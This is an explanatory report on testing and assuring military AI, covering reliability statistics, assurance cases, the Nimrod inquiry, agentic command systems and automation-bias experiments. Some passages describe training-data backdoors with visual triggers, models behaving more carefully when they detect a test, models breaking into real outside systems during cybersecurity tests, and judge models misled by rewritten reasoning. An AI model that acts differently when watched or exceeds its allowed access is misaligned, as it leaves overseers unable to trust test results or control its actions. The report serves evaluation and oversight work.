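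A simulation is useful only to the extent that it matches reality, and AI makes that match harder to check. A learned model may react to image details that no human would notice, so it may behave differently in a simulator than in the real world even when the simulator looks perfect to an engineer. Live tests usually cover only a small part of what the simulator covers, so most of its results remain unconfirmed. The Department of Defense says the best simulations run the system's actual software in real time, because other simulations may miss important failures. This again requires the government to have bought the rights to the software.

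Testers also have to look for failures on purpose. Design of experiments, the standard method for planning military tests, spreads a limited number of trials across the conditions and estimates performance between them. DOT&E still favours it for getting the most from scarce test resources. But the method assumes that performance varies smoothly, and the Department of Defense warns that it therefore tends to make learned systems look more predictable than they are. Testers can reconcile the two positions by using designed experiments to estimate average performance and deliberately searching for the worst performance.

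In such a search, each result determines the next trial. A tester might take an image of a tank that the recogniser finds, lower the sun a little, add some netting and keep going until the recogniser misses it. The search shows that certain failures exist and what they look like, so that engineers can fix them or commanders can avoid them. Finding 40 failures in 1,000 attempts does not imply a failure rate of 4 per cent, because the tester was steering towards failures.

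A National Academies committee was sceptical of much published research on attacking AI. Many of the attacks need unrestricted access to the model, which an enemy is unlikely to get if the Air Force protects its systems in the usual ways. The researchers' benchmark data also didn't represent real operations well. But the committee had doubts about the defences too, because they worked only against known attacks and often reduced ordinary performance.

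Backdoors are especially hard to find. An enemy who can tamper with training data might teach a recogniser to ignore any vehicle with a certain painted mark. The recogniser would then pass any number of tests in which the mark did not appear. The committee warned that testers may be unable to detect some backdoors until the trigger appears.

Formal methods can sometimes prove mathematically that no input within a stated range will produce a particular dangerous output, which trials cannot do. The Department of Defense cites a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a neural network with 10,000 neurons, but large language models are orders of magnitude bigger. Testers also have to define the dangerous output precisely, which is easier for a collision than for a bad intelligence summary.

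### Trials with users

Engineers usually add the model to the larger system in steps, first in a digital simulation, then with some real hardware, then in a prototype. New failures can appear at each step, because a model that worked alone may receive late or altered data from the parts around it. Some designs include a monitor that switches control to a simpler backup when the model receives unfamiliar inputs. Testers must then check that the monitor detects these inputs in time and that the backup can do the job. If the backup is a person, testers must also check whether that person is alert enough to take over.

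Field trials should use typical soldiers, not engineers, contractors or what testers call "golden" crews. A typical soldier may not know that the recogniser struggles in snow, or may stop checking it when three other tasks come up at once. The Department of Defense recommends measuring whether users know the system's limits and whether their trust matches how well it performs in different conditions. It also recommends unscripted trials, in which users and machines can affect each other in unplanned ways.

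A successful mission is, by itself, weak evidence that an AI system works. The crew may have hit the right vehicle because the recognition software identified it, or because the driver had seen it earlier and ignored the screen. Without a record of the information the system and the crew each had at the time, testers cannot tell whether the success would happen again in different conditions.

The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that AI can fly, in live flight. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023 the aircraft flew simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, sometimes coming within 2,000 feet of it. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but did not need to during the dogfights. The trial showed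 that AI could fly a fighter in close combat, but 21 flights are far too few to show how reliably it could do so.

### How many trials are enough

A Pentagon test official asked the National Academies committee, "How much testing is enough?" Statistics gives a partial answer for a system that either succeeds or fails at each attempt.

Let R be the reliability that testers want to demonstrate, meaning the probability of success in one trial. If a system's true reliability is R, it will succeed in n independent trials in a row with probability Rⁿ. Testers want that probability to be small, so that a system no better than R would be unlikely to pass by luck. If they want confidence C, they need Rⁿ to be no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives the number of trials, rounded up:

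n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

For 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99), or 299 trials without a failure. If testers allow one failure, they need more trials:

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Demonstrating each extra nine of reliability, such as 99.9 rather than 99 per cent, takes about ten times as many trials. Even if the X-62A had flown all 21 flights perfectly with unchanged software, the result would have supported a claim of only about 87 per cent reliability.

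The 95 per cent confidence figure means that a system with a true reliability of 99 per cent or less would pass this test at most 5 per cent of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that the system is reliable.

A strict test can also reject good systems. A system that is 99.9 per cent reliable fails at a tenth of the permitted rate, but it still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Allowing one failure in 473 trials raises its chance of passing to 92 per cent, which may justify the 174 extra trials. But testers have to choose the rule beforehand. If they plan for 299 trials, see one failure and only then extend the test to 473, a system that is exactly 99 per cent reliable has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

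The number of trials needed grows quickly when conditions vary. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather make 36 combinations, and showing 99 per cent reliability separately in each would take 10,764 trials without a failure. For an ordinary weapon, testers can skip many combinations because they can estimate its performance from results in similar conditions. Skipping combinations is much harder to justify when performance can change abruptly.

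### When the calculation misleads

The formula assumes that trials are independent, that test conditions represent real use and that the system stays the same. An enemy or a software update can make all three assumptions false.

Suppose 300 test images come from ten flights, 30 from each. Images from one flight share sun, dust and camera, so a recogniser that finds one truck will probably find the next. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images from each flight and ρ measures how alike the results from the same flight are. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 images are equivalent to about 19 independent trials, and a perfect score would support only 85 per cent reliability.

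Failures in the field can cluster in the same way. An enemy who finds a camouflage pattern that works will paint it on every tank. A faulty update can reach every drone on the same night. Two recognisers that each miss 1 per cent of tanks would both miss only one tank in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but they may miss exactly the same tanks if they share a fault.

Test conditions can be unrepresentative even when nobody interferes. Suppose a vehicle recogniser finds 99 per cent of vehicles in the desert and 30 per cent in snow, and a fifth of its missions are over snow. Its overall rate is 85 per cent, but an enemy who learns of the weakness will move in the snow, so the overall rate hardly matters. An update can also make earlier tests unrepresentative without changing the model. For example, if new camera software sharpens the picture, the old test images become a poor guide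 to what the model now receives.

Strictly speaking, an updated model is a new, untested system. If the change is small, the earlier trial results still provide some evidence about it, but the formula cannot determine how much. An enemy may also corrupt the data that engineers use to retrain the system, so that retraining makes its performance worse.

The formula therefore gives a minimum number of trials. A ministry needs at least 299 to claim 99 per cent reliability at this level of confidence from trials alone, and it still has to defend the three assumptions. Those assumptions are harder to defend for AI agents, because each step an agent takes alters the conditions for the next.

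### Monitoring after fielding

Even a well-tested model can drift, or get worse, as tactics, equipment and missions change. Engineers usually look for drift by comparing recent inputs with the training data, which requires recording what the model receives and produces. The Department of Defense notes that the recording equipment may not be necessary for any single mission. Designers short of space and power may therefore leave it out unless testers ask for it early.

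Changed inputs are only a warning sign, and measuring errors is harder because nobody in the field has a list of the vehicles that the recogniser missed. Analysts can look for these misses by examining a random sample of images in which it found nothing. The Department of Defense also recommends fielding a system in phases and deciding in advance what level of performance will trigger intervention. Without a threshold set in advance, a unit that has come to depend on the system may explain away each small decline.

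Updates need their own tests. The National Academies committee agreed with DOT&E that mission-critical and safety-critical systems, especially those that can lead to lethal effects, should have an operational test before each substantive update enters service. The test could take place in a realistic simulation, and the committee expected later updates usually to need less testing than early ones. Reduced testing is sensible when the changes are small, but harder to justify when a supplier replaces the whole model, as the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models encourages. Test teams that would once have disbanded after fielding have to stay in place and be funded.

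### What the Air Force lacked in 2023

The National Academies study found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. Project teams mostly improvised, though they generally followed sound commercial practice. The Air Force also had no standard way to measure how well people and AI systems worked together. Its AI work had focused on image and language software and had not fully addressed how to test whole systems. DOT&E had not yet issued formal Pentagon-wide guidance on AI and had no dedicated AI red team.

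Much of the missing guidance now exists. The 2024 manual covers operational tests, the February 2025 guidebook covers developmental tests, and the Department of Defense (2025) added a companion guidebook on autonomous systems in September. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity and software, says that manuals set out what testing is required and guidebooks explain how to do it. The manual requires testers to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it, which addresses one of the committee's main criticisms.

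The committee also found no clear line between developmental and operational testing of AI, and called for designers, testers and users to work together much more closely. The Pentagon's DOT&E now wants to greatly reduce, "if not eliminate", the separation between tests by contractors, developmental testers and operational testers. This should reveal faults while they are still cheap to fix, but it also gives developers more chances to learn what the testers will look for, which makes the independent test set more important.

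Writing guidance has been easier than developing methods. Department of Defense rules require officials to check and approve the data behind a model for its intended use, but in February 2025 the department acknowledged that nobody had issued official guidance on how to comply. Measures of human-machine teamwork were still incomplete. The department's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

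The largest gap concerns general-purpose models. In 2023 the National Academies found no way to measure how much a language model's fabrications would affect the tasks people used it for. The 2024 manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. It therefore gives testers no procedure for the language models that analysts use in the Maven Smart System. In March 2026 DOT&E announced that it and its partners would overhaul the Pentagon's test policy, guidance and manuals.

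## How test results become a case for fielding

An official deciding whether to field an AI system may receive accuracy scores, simulation results, reports from user trials and a security review. An assurance case connects these results to the planned operation. It consists of claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from tests and other sources, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims once the system is in use.

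*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts with the same broad claim for every military AI system, which is that it will do its job within its defined scope and throughout its life "without introducing unacceptable risks". Developers break this into smaller claims that they can support separately.

A single case also brings together reviews that different offices usually conduct separately. Security testers may look only for familiar software flaws, while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both could pass a robot that swerves dangerously when its camera picks up a pattern an enemy designed to fool it.

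### A case for target-ranking software

Suppose a brigade headquarters wants a decision-support system that ranks possible targets. Every few minutes it produces a list of ten, and an officer accepts or rejects each one. A small assurance case for it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence from trials | What the argument has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The rankings match expert judgment | In 200 recorded exercise situations, the software's top ten contained on average 8.7 of the experts' top ten | The operation will resemble the exercises |
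| The software does not recommend protected sites, such as hospitals | Testers added 3,000 sites from the no-strike list to the candidates, and none reached a top ten | The no-strike list is complete and current |
| Officers reject wrong recommendations | Officers rejected 276 of the 300 errors that testers planted, or 92 per cent | Officers will have as much time to check as they had in the trial |

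These claims are sensible and the evidence for them is good, but the case can still fail in the last column. The testers showed that the software excludes listed sites, while the claim is about protected sites. A clinic that opened last month in a former barracks may not be on the no-strike list, so the software could recommend it as a target even while applying the list perfectly.

The finding that officers caught 92 per cent of wrong recommendations has a similar weakness. In the trial a new list arrived every half hour, so an officer had three minutes for each entry. If lists arrive every three minutes in combat, the officer will have 18 seconds for each entry, and the brigade will receive 4,800 recommendations a day instead of 480. If 2 per cent are wrong and officers still catch 92 per cent of those, about eight wrong recommendations a day will get through, compared with fewer than one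 at the pace of the trial. If hurried officers catch only 60 per cent, about 38 a day will get through.

Writing the argument down lets others see which assumption to check. The brigade could repeat the trial at combat speed or limit the software to 20 recommendations an hour, the pace at which the testers measured the officers' performance.

### The Nimrod safety case

Engineers in nuclear power, railways, offshore oil and military aviation have long used the same method, which they call a safety case. It appeals to the UK Ministry of Defence partly because staff there often move on, and a written record of safety decisions remains when they do.

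The method's best-known failure also comes from British defence. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturers had produced a safety case in 2004–05 that concluded the aircraft was safe.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how the safety case came about. Nobody at the aircraft's home base helped to write it, and few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that proved fatal, had not been properly dealt with. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely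 assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" and had collected documents to support that conclusion.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The review recommended keeping them short and calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would not assume safety. The armed forces or their regulator would write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson objects that a critique of safety cases by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson dwells on the Nimrod disaster and does not show that they fail in general. He cites published data from North Sea oil and gas as evidence in their favour.

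Two problems with the Nimrod's safety case could easily recur with AI. The supplier is the obvious party to write the case because it knows the model best, but it also wants to sell the product. Military safety cases also tended to describe old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. An AI agent may acquire a fault after the inspection, whereas the Nimrod's fault stayed in one place, where an inspector could have found it.

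### Agent Network and the study of 240 testing practices

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 with its commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The network's AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The project builds on Palantir's work for the Maven Smart System and on agent-coordination software from Lumbra, a newer company. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, says the project runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

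The Pentagon says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. It also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" on "aggressive timelines". The announcement includes no thresholds that a tester could check. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported persistent concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

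Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined how well existing methods could support promises like these. They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK or NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examined, at what stage of the system's life and by what criterion. They then identified what testers must assume about a system to use each method, and compared those assumptions with seven typical properties of agents, such as memory that lasts between sessions.

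The eight assumptions fall into four groups. Specifiability means that testers can describe a system well enough in advance to design tests for it. Stability means that their results hold across repeated trials and over time. Composability means that test results for the parts also apply to the whole system. Supervisability means that a person can act as an effective check on the system. Richard and colleagues concluded that agents weaken all eight.

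| Group | What testers assume | Why agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and test examples from each | Agents devise new actions in pursuit of a goal |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will receive | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems are known before deployment | Agents can gain tools, data and helper agents after approval |
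| Stability | Repeated trials sample one stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Memory changes an agent's behaviour without any update |
| Stability | The goal stays the same | Agents reorder their priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents send each other free text that testers have not seen |
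| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has time to intervene | Agents are opaque, change over time and work faster than people can check |

In one of the study's scenarios, an agent tracks unit readiness across a theatre of war and proposes new assignments. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas and, one hour before an attack, reassigning the unit that screens the main attacking force. Testers commonly group similar behaviours and try one from each group, and these two proposals could fall into the same group because both look like ordinary reassignments. A tester who tried only the maintenance move would learn nothing about the proposal that leaves the main force exposed.

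An officer could reject the dangerous proposal, but the agent sets the pace of the work, and officers have the least time for each decision when the battle is busiest. A rising approval rate might mean that the agent is improving or that officers have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues therefore want units to record which proposals officers reject and why.

In another scenario, an agent maintains a naval task group's shared picture of the ships, aircraft and submarines around it, and decides which sensors to query. If testers simulate bad weather, the agent may query different sensors, making it hard to tell whether the weather or the change of sensors caused any errors. Agent Network raises the same issue, because agents that choose what to look at influence which options a commander sees, even if the commander makes every decision.

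The naval agent also carries its memory from one watch to the next. If it infers on Monday that an unidentified vessel is a fishing boat, the officer who takes over on Tuesday may see the label without knowing that nobody confirmed it. The software has not changed, so current practice does not require a new test, yet the agent now relies on conclusions it had not reached when testers examined it. Wiping its memory at every change of watch would restore the system they tested, but the navy wanted the agent partly for its memory.

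A ministry also cannot approve a team of agents just because each member passed its own test. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two models each complied with less than 3 per cent of malicious requests, but an attacker who used them together obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time. The percentages will not carry over to command systems, because the experiment tested a deliberate attack rather than a command system.

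Richard and colleagues deduced most of the study's conclusions from how agents and test methods work. They did not test any agents, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. Several of the assumptions were already doubtful for ordinary target recognisers. The deduction about memory seems the most secure, because it requires only that an agent's behaviour depends on what it remembers, which is why agents are given memory.

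### When a model responds to the test itself

General-purpose models can also behave differently when their input contains signs of a test. A model's output depends on everything in its input, including details testers may regard as background, such as an invented place name, a database with no history or a message labelled as an exercise. A model may have learned in training to act more carefully when a situation looks like a test. Testers could then collect thousands of accurate results that do not predict how the model will behave in service.

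In November 2026, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 Astra model showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being evaluated. In October of that year, the UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone does not show whether the newer models are safer or better at detecting tests.

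Models have also made the opposite mistake of treating a real environment as a simulation. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Richard and colleagues treat the disclosures that Anthropic and OpenAI made in July 2026 as signs that testing of frontier models remains largely improvised.

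Armed forces prepare for war through exercises, so it matters to them whether an agent behaves differently in an exercise than in a live operation. It might be unusually careful in an exercise that it recognises, or reckless in a live operation that it mistakes for an exercise. Testers can look for this difference by running the same scenario with and without exercise labels and other obvious clues. They can also run the agent on live data alongside the staff, while hiding its recommendations from decision-makers. Neither method is conclusive, because the agent may respond to clues that the testers have overlooked.

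### Narrower claims that evidence can support

Richard and colleagues found that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims that testers could support if the methods mature.

Testers can claim that an agent works for one job under stated conditions, such as proposing moves for supply units within one corps. Developers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, then test it on a sample of situations within those limits. This approach suits war less well because an enemy will try to create situations outside the limits.

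An agent may propose a sound plan after reading a supply report for the wrong unit, and a tester who grades only the plan would miss the error. Testers can also examine a record of each source the agent consulted and each tool it used. People cannot read thousands of these records, so researchers have tried using language models as judges, but the judges are easy to mislead. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judges' false-positive rate rose by as much as 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues recommend using such judges to explore and sort results, but not to certify a system.

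A separate program can enforce rules on an agent by checking each action before the agent carries it out. For example, it might block the agent from reassigning a screening unit without the commander's approval. Testers don't need to predict every plan the agent could devise to check that this rule works. The method is limited to rules that someone can write precisely, which excludes "follow the commander's intent".

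Testers can give the agent the same task many times, with the same software, tools and starting memory, and measure how much its behaviour varies. Without that baseline, they cannot tell a real change from chance. The variation can be large. Of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven had reported effects smaller than the ordinary differences between runs.

The other claims are harder to support. For example, if an officer corrects the "fishing boat" label, testers would have to show that the correction reaches every summary, plan or agent that relied on the mistake. Many of the proposed methods exist only in early research papers, and nobody has validated them in military command.

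None of the ten claims covers supervisability. Supporting a claim about supervisability requires experiments on people, which the study left out. It also requires a measured baseline of the agent's behaviour, so that people's reliance on the agent can be judged against it. The Pentagon's central assurance about Agent Network, that commanders remain in charge of every decision, is therefore among the hardest to support with the study's methods.

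### Approval that expires

If an agent's behaviour can change without an update, the evidence for its approval can go out of date without anyone noticing. Richard and colleagues therefore propose treating the decision to field an agent as ongoing. The approval would state the conditions under which its evidence expires, and each remaining uncertainty would have a named owner. Kapusta and colleagues similarly require developers to reassess every AI system at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies a risk that may have been missed.

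An approval for the target-ranking software might last 90 days and cover one version of the model, one set of data sources and up to 20 recommendations an hour. It would lapse early if the supplier replaced the model, the brigade connected a new source or the rankings changed by more than an agreed amount.

Testers could detect such a change in a system that accumulates memory by keeping a frozen copy of the version they approved. They would periodically give the copy a sample of live inputs and compare its output with the fielded system's. Suppose the two share 95 per cent of their top-ten entries in the first week but only 80 per cent in the tenth. If that drop exceeds the normal variation between runs, the memory accumulated in service has probably changed the fielded system's behaviour. Testers would then have to find out whether the change was an improvement, since a system that has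 learned about a new enemy tactic should also differ from the frozen copy.

Other industries already use parts of this scheme. Richard and colleagues draw on aviation and nuclear power for the idea that a change in behaviour should trigger a new approval. They also point to American rules for medical devices, which let a manufacturer get a limited set of future changes approved in advance. A ministry could handle routine updates this way and keep full reviews for a new model or a new role.

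A commander could object that all this is too slow for war. Enemy tactics may change every week, and test teams are small. If renewal takes three months, the Pentagon cannot meet its 30-day target for new models, and the approved version will always be several models behind. Soldiers could also lose a tool that protects them if its approval runs out during a battle. Even Kapusta and colleagues say the Pentagon must field AI faster than it has in the past.

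Kapusta and colleagues argue, however, that a clear process saves time, because developers know from the start what they have to show and separate offices no longer ask them to repeat tests or rewrite the same report. This is plausible, but Kapusta and colleagues offer no measurements from programmes that have tried it, and the templates and guides they expect to speed up the process further are still to come.

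Renewal can also be much quicker than the original approval, because testers can rerun stored tests overnight and compare the system with its frozen copy while it remains in use. An expired approval need not mean switching the system off. The ranking software could go back to showing possible targets on a map without ranking them, or an authorised senior officer could extend the approval and record why. An expiry date gives a commander more reason to notice when old results have become misleading, which happens sooner the faster the war changes.

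This answer works better for the ranking software than for an agent, because the brigade can test each new version of the software against a stored set of situations and expert rankings. For agents, Richard and colleagues say the main unresolved question is how much behaviour must change, and in what way, before an approval should lapse. If a ministry sets the limit too low, constant alerts may lead officials to renew approvals automatically, much as their predecessors signed off the Nimrod. Too high a limit could let a dangerous change go unnoticed. Until testers have evidence for where to set it, a ministry would do better to allow an agent only a few actions and have separate software enforce that restriction.

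## Why operators rely on a system too much or too little

Many arguments for fielding an AI system assume that a person will catch its mistakes. How often that happens depends on whether the system is right on a given occasion and whether the operator acts on its output, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Operator follows the system | Operator overrides the system |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Correct use | Under-reliance |
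| System is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct override |

In 1983, a warning computer reported an American missile launch to the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. He did not alert his superiors because he believed, correctly, that the report was false. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that people who want a human in the loop are presumably picturing someone like Petrov.

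Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. It can lead to errors of commission, in which the operator acts on a wrong output, as when an analyst reports a tractor as a rocket launcher because the software labelled it one. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, as when an analyst skips a field full of tanks because the software marked nothing there. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when the evidence favours it.

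The share of outputs that operators follow is a poor measure of whether they rely on a system too much or too little. Suppose a system is right 900 times in 1,000 and its operator follows it 900 times. The operator may have made no mistakes, by following every correct output and overriding every wrong one, or may have made 200, by following all 100 wrong outputs and overriding 100 correct ones. Testers therefore need to measure both how often operators follow the system when it is wrong and how often they override it when it is right.

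### How a better system can produce worse decisions

Suppose analysts use an AI system to label vehicles in images, and it labels 900 of every 1,000 correctly. Because mistakes are common, the analysts check every label against the image, catching 80 of the 100 mistakes and missing 20. The ministry then buys a system that labels 960 correctly. Because mistakes are now less common, the analysts begin to skim and catch only 10 of the 40. They now miss 30 mistakes, compared with 20 before.

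If a is the system's accuracy and c is the share of its mistakes that people catch, then:

share of mistakes that get through = (1 − a) × (1 − c)

For the old recogniser this is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 per cent, and for the new one it is 0.04 × 0.75, or 3 per cent. Analysts would have to catch half of the new recogniser's mistakes to match the old result. If they stopped checking altogether, the recogniser would need to be 98 per cent accurate. The formula leaves out correct labels that analysts wrongly change. Careful checkers will change a few, and the old recogniser loses its advantage if they wrongly change ten or more of its 900 correct labels.

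When a recogniser becomes more accurate, it is reasonable for operators to check it less, up to a point, because each check finds fewer mistakes. But a test of the recogniser alone would show only the improvement, not the reduction in checking. There is some evidence that people check less as a system becomes more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

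Speed adds to the problem. In a US Air Force experiment called DASH-2, AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all the plans would have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025), and someone still has to find the ones that would fail. In a later round against American, Canadian and British personnel, at least one AI tool also made fewer errors than the humans (Breaking Defense, 2026). These results compare people with software, so they do not show how many of the software's errors people would catch when using it. That matters more as plans become more numerous and errors rarer.

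### Experiments on identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023 preprint, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after seeing an adviser's. Each person did ten trials, on average about one of them without advice. For each of the others, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and whether they said it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still being tested and trained.

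People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the trials in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

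However, changing an answer can be a good decision, and many of these people had little reason to prefer their first one. In practice rounds they had correctly identified 53 per cent of the aircraft, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Among people who did badly in practice, those who knew least about AI were right about half the time when they changed an answer on an AI's advice, while those who knew most were right nearly 70 per cent of the time.

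In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI adviser was wrong in the easier trials, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent. As a share of all the easier trials with an AI adviser, including those in which the advice was right, the figures were 3.9 and 9.0 per cent.

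The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent for the public. The gap in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and knowledge of AI. They think military education probably helped but say they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and chatbots became common in between.

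The study's other main finding, on under-reliance, is less secure because the rate is probably much too high. Both groups appear to have rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which suggests that the cadets were harder to mislead but no readier to take good advice. But the researchers counted a rejection whenever the advice was correct and the person did not change their answer. This seems to include trials in which the person was right from the start, because the number of trials in the calculation is close to the number of all easy trials with an AI adviser. A cadet who named the aircraft correctly and then heard the AI agree would have been counted as rejecting its advice.

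Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets gained nothing by heeding the description. The result shows that future officers give weight to a claim of testing, which is good if the claim is true but dangerous if the tests are out of date or were done in other conditions.

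### Experiments on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the stakes more vivid by having participants play a drone operator and reminding them that errors could kill children. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with the symbol of an enemy or a civilian ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had said that it could make mistakes, and its advice was random.

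| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance had little effect on how often people changed their answers. Online, people reversed 67.9 per cent of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed by text. Their confidence in their first answer mattered more. In the laboratory, people who changed their answer had rated that confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

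These rates look far higher than Horowitz and Kahn's 23 per cent, but that figure includes trials in which the adviser agreed with the participant. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, people in the aircraft experiment changed their answers in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements. Participants in the drone task also never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which gave them a reason to defer to it. The drone experiment shows that people placed a great deal of trust in an unknown machine without evidence, but not that they would keep doing so after watching it fail.

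People did better when they could check the advice. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), including a researcher from the British defence laboratory Dstl, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Participants could see each face alongside the guidance, which was wrong half the time. People with AI guidance agreed with it on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and on 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 66 per cent, about the same as for people who judged the faces without guidance in an earlier study. Participants who said they always used the guidance were about eight percentage points less accurate than those who read it but did not use it.

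In Pearson and colleagues' experiment, guidance from a human had much the same effect as guidance from an AI, so some of what people call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. The contrast with the drone task also suggests that targeting software should keep the original image on screen next to the label.

### Cadets, serving officers and radiologists

A few studies have tested people closer to the job. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months of command exercises working with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After written advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 49 per cent of the robot's group and 48 per cent of the human's group changed their choice. When the adviser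 then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice did so again, and 16 of them returned to their original one.

There was no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show over-reliance. All the cadets received advice, so it also cannot rule out that some changed their minds only because the researchers asked again. Still, it is uncomfortable that so many future officers shifted their views one way and then the other without learning any new facts about the war.

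In a survey experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, serving officers rated their trust in hypothetical military AI systems whose features varied at random (Lushenko 2026, in *AI, trust, and the war room*). On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the system shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 when the system caused the most civilian casualties. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, "no matter how good it is."

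The survey is useful evidence of what officers want from AI, but it measured only what they said about trust. None of them had to decide whether a particular output was right. The same officers might act differently when the staff is short of time, for example by accepting dozens of recommendations an hour.

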